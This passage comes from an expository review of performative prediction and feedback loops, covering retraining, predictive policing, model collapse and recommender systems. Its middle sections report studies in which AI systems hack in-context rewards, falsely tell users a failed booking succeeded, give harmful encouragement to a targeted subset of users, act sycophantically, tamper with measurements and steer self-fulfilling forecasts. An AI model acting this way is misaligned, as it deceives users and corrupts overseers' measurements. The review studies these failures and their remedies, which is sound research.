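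The platform can't discover from data gathered at the stable point that predicting 0.375 would do better. Visitors there click 42.9% of the time, and on that data a prediction of 0.375 scores 0.2478, worse than the stable model's 0.2449. Its score improves to 0.2438 only after the platform deploys it and the click rate falls. Every other prediction also does worse on the stable model's data, because a stable model is by definition the best fit to that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can check that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that certifying it as optimal requires knowing how every other model would do after its own deployment.

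In the early rounds of retraining, the click rate differed under each prediction, which was a clue that the predictions were influencing the clicks. A developer who assumes that the old data is simply out of date will discard it and miss the clue.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the existing data better, from steering, which lowers the error by changing the data. Moving from 0.429 to 0.375 raises the error on the existing data by 0.0029, but steering lowers the error by 0.0040.

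The net improvement is less than half a percent, so the platform loses little by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are always close when the influence is weak. The distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In this example the bound is 0.3 and the actual distance is 0.054.

With stronger influence, the stable point can be the worst choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The same happens on the video platform if visitors click with probability $0.2+0.6\theta$. Retraining still converges, because $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, and it settles at a prediction of 0.5. Clicks are then as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the error of 0.25 is the highest that any prediction from 0 to 1 would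 produce. A prediction of 0 would lower the click rate to 20%, a prediction of 1 would raise it to 80%, and either would reduce the error to 0.2. As with the bank run, the results are very different, but accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### When the world responds slowly

The basic theory assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first and finish reacting before the next round of training. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route advice, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's new model treats them.

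To model slow reactions, researchers replace the distribution map with a transition map, $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta, Q)$, which takes the model in use, $\theta$, and the current data distribution, $Q$, and returns the next distribution. Loan applicants, for instance, can change their finances only by a limited amount at a time, so their finances next year depend on their finances now.

A model $\theta$ and a distribution $Q$ are then stable together when people have finished adapting, so that $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q)=Q$, and the model is the best fit to $Q$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a proof by Brown and colleagues that retraining also converges in this setting, under a broader version of the sensitivity condition. The optimal model is now the one that minimises the long-term performative risk, which is the error that remains if the developer keeps one model in place until the data stops changing.

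Memory can make the better model look worse at first. In the earlier platform example, visitors click with probability $0.3+0.3\theta$, but suppose the click rate now moves only half of the remaining distance to its new level each month. If the platform replaces the stable prediction of 0.429 with the optimal one of 0.375, the click rate falls only to 42.1% after a month. The new model's error is then 0.2458, compared with 0.2449 for the old one, so a one-month trial would favour the old model. The new model's error falls to 0.2448 after two months and then approaches 0.2438. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Brown and colleagues for choosing intermediate models that suit the period while people are still adapting.

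The strength of the influence can change too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by Góis and colleagues in which people lose trust in inaccurate predictions and react less to them. An optimum that relies on publishing miscalibrated forecasts could then lose its advantage.

### Patrols that decide where crime is recorded

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Predictive policing sends officers where the records show the most crime. In the patrol model of Ensign and colleagues, it has the same problem as the lender because officers log crimes only where they go.

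The model is an urn process. Red balls stand for crimes logged in region A and black balls for crimes logged in region B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the region that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ in region A and $\lambda_B$ in region B, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

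When the two rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 300 red and 100 black, the share of red almost certainly stays near 75%, even though the regions have the same amount of crime.

The urn also shows why the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol when the rates differ. Let $x$ be region B's share of the balls. The next ball to go in is black with probability

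$$\frac{x\lambda_B}{x\lambda_B+(1-x)\lambda_A},$$

which is greater than $x$ whenever $\lambda_B$ is greater than $\lambda_A$. Region B's share therefore tends to rise until almost nothing is left for region A.

With the earlier example's rates of 10% in region A and 11% in region B, however, the runaway is very slow. Region B's log grows roughly as the 1.1th power of region A's. If both start with 100 logged crimes, region B reaches 90% of the patrols only after the department logs trillions more crimes. For regions this similar, the department's starting records matter much more than the runaway.

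Those records can be badly wrong. Ensign and colleagues used data on drug crime in Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had compiled. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen region had 7. Estimates of drug use based on public health data suggest that the first region should get 61% of their shared patrols, but allocating patrols in proportion to the records would give it 99%. In simulations where old records gradually disappeared from the urn, the first region ended up with every patrol within 1,000 days.

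Their correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. If region A gets 90% of the patrols, the department deletes the records of 90% of the crimes officers discover there, and 10% of those they discover in region B. If $x$ is again B's share, the chance that a day adds a black ball is now $x(1-x)\lambda_B$, and the chance that it adds a red one is $x(1-x)\lambda_A$. The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both, so the urn converges to the true ratio of crime rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Reports from residents don't depend on where officers go, so the department keeps all of them.

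The researchers also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime somewhat as seismologists predict aftershocks. Each incident temporarily raises the expected rate nearby. The correction changed only the program's input records. Across 300 simulated years, the unmodified program's allocations varied wildly and didn't settle at the right split. With the correction, the allocations stayed around the right split but were still noisy.

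The correction depends on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work if officers look harder in one region or if residents of one region report fewer crimes. The correction also works slowly when patrols are very uneven. If one region gets 99% of them, the department deletes nearly everything officers find there and rarely visits the other. The urn model also keeps crime rates fixed, whereas real patrols may deter crime. A department's patrols could then change both the amount of crime and the record of it, which are the two problems this section describes.

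### Text written by earlier models

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and earlier models wrote some of that text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. They found that the models first lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. Later generations produce a narrow range of output that barely resembles the original data. The researchers call both stages model collapse.

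Sampling alone can make words disappear over successive models. If a model only copies word frequencies from its training text and then writes a text of the same length to train the next model, a rare word may by chance not appear in the new text. The next model gives that word a frequency of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If this continues long enough, only one word survives, and each word's chance of being the survivor is its share of the original text. Real models add further errors, because a network may be unable to represent the distribution exactly and training may not find the best fit.

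Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for the normal distribution, the bell curve. Each generation estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples, then draws new samples from the fitted distribution. The variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Model collapse can take a very long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to $n$ of its own samples loses its spread after roughly $n$ generations. It also finds that the time a model takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

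Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, OPT-125m, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that, and repeated the process. Training on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, from 115 to 34. Versions trained only on generated text scored worse than 34 but still learned part of the task. Later versions also produced some text that the first would never have written. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

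### The argument over accumulating data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web adds to the old and doesn't replace it. They compared the two cases using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. With $d$ input variables, $T$ data points per generation and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error after $n$ generations is

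$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

if each new dataset replaces the last, and

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

if the data accumulates. The sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. It stays small because the batch from generation $i$ makes up only a fraction $1/i$ of the data at that point, and squared error reduces the effect of its noise to $1/i^2$. After 100 generations the error is 100 times its initial value with replacement, but 1.63 times with accumulation. Having more data isn't enough to explain this. If each generation trains on a growing dataset that is entirely synthetic, the error after 100 generations is about five times the initial value and keeps rising.

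Their experiments mostly agreed. They trained small language models on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Replacing the stories in each generation raised the error, while accumulating them kept it level or lowered it. Accumulating data also kept the error roughly level in a model that generates molecular shapes. In a model that generates faces, the error kept rising, though far more slowly than with replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

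Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were much more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse*, concluding that even 1% synthetic data can be enough, in their regression setting, to stop larger and larger training sets from improving the model. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that the error stays below a ceiling, because the error can do so without continuing to fall as the dataset grows.

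Disagreements like this are common because researchers define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. The bell-curve theorem also combines two effects, a drifting mean and disappearing tails, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that only the drifting mean makes the distance from the original grow.

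They argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers throwing away all their real data after each model generation, which developers don't do. But they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. It could particularly harm minority groups, and a model's average error can hide it.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) examines when models that train on one another's output collapse. A model that keeps training only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that learns from it, even one that also has a stable source of data. If every chain of training leads back to stable data, the error stays limited over any number of generations. A model that no longer changes counts as a stable source, which helps explain why developers can train small models entirely on the output of a larger one. The proofs cover linear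 regression and a broad class of other statistical estimators, but not large language models.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes model collapse as almost impossible to reverse and says that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Its less controversial advice is to keep enough real data in every round and use watermarks to filter out generated text. It also recommends watching for early signs, such as less varied wording and worse performance on rare names and topics. Cautious settings for generating text make the problem worse, because a model that always picks likely words leaves the rare ones out of the next training set.

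The evidence that collapse is inevitable is weak for developers who keep their original data, since the proofs and most of the experiments show a limit to the damage. There is better evidence that models gradually lose rare material and that synthetic text reduces the benefit of additional data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) starts from the finding that accumulating data prevents complete collapse, and instead estimates the probability that a model's coverage of a chosen set of rare cases will fall below a given level within a set number of rounds. It also allows coverage to recover between rounds, which the simple word-copying model rules out.

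## Systems rewarded for changing what they predict

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it doesn't reward a system for changing the world, even though the system's predictions can do so. A system has an incentive to change what it predicts when the process that trains or selects it also depends on the effects of its output. If developers score the system on accuracy, it can then raise its score by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. If they score it on approval, it can do so by helping people or by changing what they want and believe. It can also raise its score by altering only the measurement.

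### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for distribution shift that a system itself causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts. They studied learners that exploit these shifts when their designers want them only to predict. A learner has an incentive to cause a shift if doing so would improve its score, and the incentive is hidden if the learner acts as though it were absent, for instance because training never connects causing the shift with its later effect on the score.

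The researchers built two small test environments. In the first, a predictor guesses two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes all the randomness from the other on the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and can reduce later error by more than that. In the second, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but loses a whole point on the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time.

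Learners with ordinary training behaved as intended in both tests. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No learner's own training rewarded it for improving future conditions, but learners that happened to have made their surroundings easier scored better, so the method copied them. Large populations and frequent copying made failure more likely.

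Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs of the dilemma, without any copying. The learner mostly repeats its last move, so it cooperates mainly after cooperating, which gives a reward of 0, and defects mainly after defecting, which gives a reward of −½. It therefore overestimates the value of cooperating.

The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates the learners among copies of the environment, so when a learner improves one copy, a competitor gets the benefit. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, although small populations with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a third environment, a toy news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy sooner but also changed the simulated audience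 faster. Krueger and colleagues had built the audience's reactions into the simulation, so that result shows only that selection can speed up such a change. These are early experiments on very small models, but they show that a developer can get different behaviour by changing only the procedure that selects the learners, while keeping the same score.

### Chatbots that raise their own ratings

A language model can exploit a score without further training by using feedback within a conversation to raise its rating while the quality of its work stalls or falls. This is called in-context reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, with a second copy of the model scoring each draft and suggesting changes. The second copy rated the revised essays far higher than human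 readers did, and the human scores fell in the last round.

A fresh copy of the judge, shown one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's general taste in essays does not explain the gap. The shared history of drafts and comments inflated the ratings. When the author and the judge saw different amounts of that history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, but the problem has not disappeared as models have improved. *COBALT* (2026) found a considerable amount of in-context reward hacking in recent models that revised code in response to faulty tests, and training on faulty feedback removed only part of it.

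Training a model on users' ratings can make its behaviour worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to encourage them by leaving out the drawbacks. This second setting comes closest to steering, because the model raised its score by changing what users did, but the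 researchers call it unrealistic.

They then made only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character, gave them harmful encouragement, and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, did not distinguish this model from the original. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations stopped the false booking reports, but the trained model started discouraging users from booking instead.

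No real people took part, and language models supplied all the ratings. The experiments show what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but they do not measure how many users do this.

Evidence from real users suggests that some prefer chatbot responses that could distort their beliefs or judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common type of severe risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar preference in everyday tasks. People rated sycophantic versions of a chatbot higher for respect and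 satisfaction than a version told to put accuracy first, although the sycophantic versions were much less accurate when users pressured them.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because a trial with a small group of users went well. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to earn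 them.

OpenAI thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the effect. This was an early assessment of changes released together, and it cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

Most sycophancy may come from sources other than approval training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose more in a later stage that rewarded verifiable answers, from 82% to 94%.

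*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why results might vary. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. Yang and colleagues' result is good evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because the preference stage in their models used prepared pairs of better and worse answers rather than ratings of a released version's answers.

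The false booking report raised the user's rating but did nothing to fix the booking. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes a general form of this problem, in which an AI system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it achieved a good result. Adding more measurements therefore helps only if the system cannot influence them all. Each of the benchmark's four text datasets contains a trusted set of cases, where overseers understand the actions well enough to avoid tampering, and a wider set where tampering sometimes happened but nobody knows in which cases. A detector has to separate real successes from false ones when every measurement reports success. The paper reports much room for improvement in both the detection methods and the datasets. Without a working detector, retraining on apparent successes would also reward the false ones.

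### When the best score goes to a self-fulfilling forecast

A forecaster that only publishes probabilities can have a similar incentive. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, and squared error is an example. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

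Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Depositors react to it, and the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% come true. With $q=f(p)$, the expected squared error is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which gives these values:

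| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

To minimize its error, a forecaster should announce that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by about five percentage points and makes a run very likely, whereas the bank would probably survive if the forecaster announced the accurate forecast of 10%. As in the earlier bank run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both self-fulfilling, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

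As on the video platform, a system scores better when outcomes are far from 50%, because they are easier to predict. Short of certainty, it still almost always has a reason to misreport slightly. A small misstatement near an accurate forecast barely lowers the score, because the error is at its minimum there, but the shift it causes in the outcome changes the score in direct proportion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for responses drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the resulting probabilities exactly unless it rules out some outcome. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

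### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is a better scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer wants, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. Under these rules, the stakes vary greatly with the probability. A human expert might stand to earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents near 50%, and a model trained this way could predict badly wherever little was at stake. Every rule that achieves such precision has this defect, and no rule can achieve that precision with three or more outcomes. When several forecasts would come true if made, the rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs simpler rules that discourage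 manipulation, but in a model that includes audits, which someone would have to carry out.

Developers can instead rely on ordinary retraining. If retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast comes true. But whether the bank is likely to survive then depends on whether the starting forecast, which is arbitrary, was above or below 60%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the reward for influence altogether. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In their counterfactual oracle, a random "erasure" occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. In all other cases the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ the answer and $S$ a proper scoring rule, the reward is

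$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure $E$ happens and 0 otherwise. The best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads the forecast. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle has readers only when its reward is zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing which events can affect the reward.

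The oracle learns only from erased answers, which people never see. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it learns from about one question in a hundred. A machine must be able to check the answers, and people must still produce the outcomes. For example, if the question is whether a treatment works, people have to test the treatment even when the prediction is erased.

The oracle's answer also describes what would happen if nobody read it, so publishing the answer can make it wrong. In the earlier flu example, a counterfactual oracle would announce that 60% of the town will fall ill, and 30% would. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies that did better when the published prediction was higher. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the oracle's correct answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8, whereas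 a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that this is an advantage for warnings, since people who ask about future dangers hope to prove the forecast wrong. In that paper's version of the oracle, answers are erased only in a hypothetical world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real ones.

A user could also ask a predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests. If that scenario contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people consider safe. This limits the harm a message can do, but giving an answer on the list can still make it true, so they advise against asking questions where that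 might happen.

A newer proposal is to make predictors compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts from a case by Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a particular outcome and asks a forecaster about two actions. The first gives a 50% chance of the outcome and the second 25%. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens after the chosen action. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims the first action has a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the second and the expected score rises to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

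Hudson's remedy subtracts the rivals' average score from each forecaster's own. Suppose a second forecaster is honest, and the decision-maker trusts the more favourable forecast for each action. The decision-maker then takes the first action despite the lie. The liar scores −0.92 and the rival −0.69, so the liar's net score is −0.22. Steering toward a more predictable action no longer raises a forecaster's net score, since it would raise the rival's score just as much. Hudson proves that with this zero-sum scoring the decision-maker ends up with the best action and honest forecasts about it, and that no other kind of scoring that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee this.

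The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Forecasts about rejected actions can remain somewhat inaccurate unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random. The decision-maker also has to describe the actions in detail, because a forecast can still influence any detail left unspecified. In a simulation with eight actions, predictors without zero-sum scoring became better at forecasting the action taken but worse across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Zero-sum scoring prevented this and also corrected predictors that had already learned the behavior. Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

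### Training only on the past

These remedies may be unnecessary if developers train a predictor only on events that are already over. Its answers can't change those events, so training never rewards it for influencing outcomes. Some language models already learn to forecast this way. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training models on questions about news events with known outcomes, using five proper scoring rules as rewards.

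*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a design for safe AI on this idea. Under its strict conditions, developers must not use the outcomes of released predictions as a training signal for the current model, or choose between saved versions of a model by comparing their accuracy after release. The second condition would be easy to break by accident, because keeping the version with the best record looks like good practice. Population-based training made the same kind of selection when it revealed the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Developers may add observations made after release to a larger dataset for a later model, as ordinary evidence. The data will then contain the earlier model's influence, but nothing selects for that influence as long as developers keep to the conditions.

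The behaviour might still appear without the reward. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it is in use and can tell that its forecasts affect the outcome, and start choosing forecasts by their expected score. Competition between companies could also favour predictors that influence outcomes. Tests by Yang and colleagues give some support to the first warning, because models were sycophantic before anyone rewarded them for approval, apparently having learned it from the text they imitated.

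Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such imitation by labelling most training text as a claim that somebody made, so that the model learns to explain the claim and not to repeat it. They also prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The limit is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training gives no signal that favours them. That argument is plausible but much weaker than the proof. They also specify what the labelling system must do but do not build it.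 The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of AI agents built on the predictor.

Such a predictor could still cause a bank run if people believed its forecast. When any one of several forecasts would come true if made, the design leaves the choice to separate software with explicit rules that people can inspect. In the bank example, someone would have to write a rule for choosing the 10% forecast over the 90% one.

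## Recommender systems and the preferences they learn from

A recommender system predicts which items a person will like and puts those items first. It later trains on clicks that its own rankings influenced. If its developers reward long-term engagement, it can also increase its reward by making people easier to please. Simulations show how this loop could make people behave more alike or change what they want. Experiments on real platforms have found large effects on what people see, but effects on their political opinions over weeks or months have ranged from undetectable to modest.

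### From a predicted interest to the next training set

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a typical loop. The system predicts each user's interest in every available item and displays the items sorted by predicted interest. The user picks something, usually from near the top, and the platform records the choice. The next version of the system trains on that record.

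A recommender system's record of user choices reflects both what users like and where the system placed each item in the list. In one model, an item's appeal is multiplied by $n^{-0.8}$, where $n$ is its position, which roughly matches how click rates fall in practice. A user will therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if it looks at least 6.3 times as attractive.

Three effects can look the same in such a record. Suppose a visitor to a video site likes cooking and football equally, and clicks on half of the videos shown on each. The visitor's first few clicks happened to be on cooking, so the site now displays eight cooking videos and two football videos. The visitor clicks on four cooking videos and one football video. Anyone counting only clicks would conclude that the visitor prefers cooking four to one. This error, caused by what the system displayed, is called exposure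 bias. Dividing clicks by videos displayed for each subject removes it, because both click rates are one half. But the site can do this only if it logs what it displays as well as what people click.

If the site uses the click counts without correcting them, its next list may contain ten cooking videos and no football. The visitor then sees a narrower selection, although their tastes haven't changed. Division no longer helps, because the site has no new data on football, just as the police department in Ensign and colleagues' model learns nothing about a region it doesn't patrol.

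If the visitor's preferences had really changed after months of cooking videos, the visitor would click on only three in ten of the football videos that appeared. To attribute this change to the feed, a researcher would have to know how the visitor's tastes would have developed with a different feed.

### Simulated users who become more alike

The best-known studies of this loop are simulations and mathematical models, with no real users. Their designers decided in advance whether preferences could change.

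Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users with fixed preferences, adding ten new items at every step. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one with exact information about how much each user would enjoy each item. In one version, the recommenders trained once, halfway through. In the other, they trained after ten steps and then retrained at every step on all the data so far.

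The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who each watched ten videos, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each pair's score with its score under the ideal recommender.

After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than they would have been under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in how much they enjoyed their choices. Users who enjoyed their choices less than they would have under the ideal recommender tended to be the ones whose behaviour had converged most on their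 nearest neighbour's. The type of recommender also affected which items became popular. Two methods made users alike to a similar degree, but one concentrated choices on far fewer items.

Preferences never change in this simulation, so it demonstrates only exposure bias and narrowing. Users also know, on average, 98% of an item's value before they choose it, which leaves little information for a recommender to add and may exaggerate the harm done by a bad ranking. In a preliminary test, users became less alike and their enjoyment increased when the data were weighted to account for earlier recommendations.

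Chaney and colleagues also warn that if a recommender influenced a public dataset, similar recommenders will score well when researchers use that dataset to compare methods. The film site MovieLens, for example, recommends films by comparing users' behaviour, so its widely used data probably favours methods that do the same.

### Interests that run away

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) treats users' preferences as changeable. It uses "filter bubble" for the limited selection a system serves and "echo chamber" for the way repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a user's interest.

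In their simulation, $\mu$ is a user's interest in an item, and the chance of a click rises with it according to

$$\phi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}} .$$

A click changes the interest by $\delta$, and ignoring the item changes it by $-\delta$. The average change each time the item appears is therefore

$$\delta\,\bigl(2\phi(\mu)-1\bigr).$$

Suppose $\delta$ is positive. At $\mu=1$ the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by $0.46\,\delta$ on average, and at $\mu=-1$ it falls by the same amount. Indifference is a tipping point, because interest on either side of it tends to move further away. This amplifying feedback occurs inside the user and would happen even if the system displayed only this item.

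Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it started. They state that this happens to interest in every item in the simulation, but their theorem about permanent runaway covers only items with a positive $\delta$. They drew $\delta$ at random from −0.01 to 0.01, so it is negative for about half the items. For those items, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and interest drifts back toward indifference.

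The choice of recommender affects how fast a user's interests escalate. With 100 items and five displayed at a time, every method except random selection soon concentrated on five items whose appeal grew with exposure. A recommender with perfect information about the user's current interests caused faster change than two standard methods that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness to that recommender sped up the change, because it led to items that were even more reinforcing, but adding more randomness slowed it. The most reliable remedy was to keep adding new items and exploring at random, so that the system didn't have to keep displaying the same items.

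The runaway follows from the assumption that clicks strengthen interest without limit. The model is useful for comparing recommenders if people behave this way, but it provides no evidence that they do.

### Penalising a change in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* whether a developer could predict such changes before releasing a recommender. Their method trains a model on past recommendation lists and users' choices to infer how each user's preferences develop. The developer then runs a proposed recommender on these modelled users to see how their preferences change.

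Deciding which changes are bad is harder, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points: the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. If $x_t$ describes the item chosen at step $t$ and $u_t$ the user's current preferences, the recommender maximises the expected total of

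$$x_t\cdot u_t + x_t\cdot u_0 + x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}} .$$

The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two are high only if the user would also have valued the item without the recommender's influence.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted toward whatever the feed made convenient. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items for three recommenders, judged by each set of preferences.

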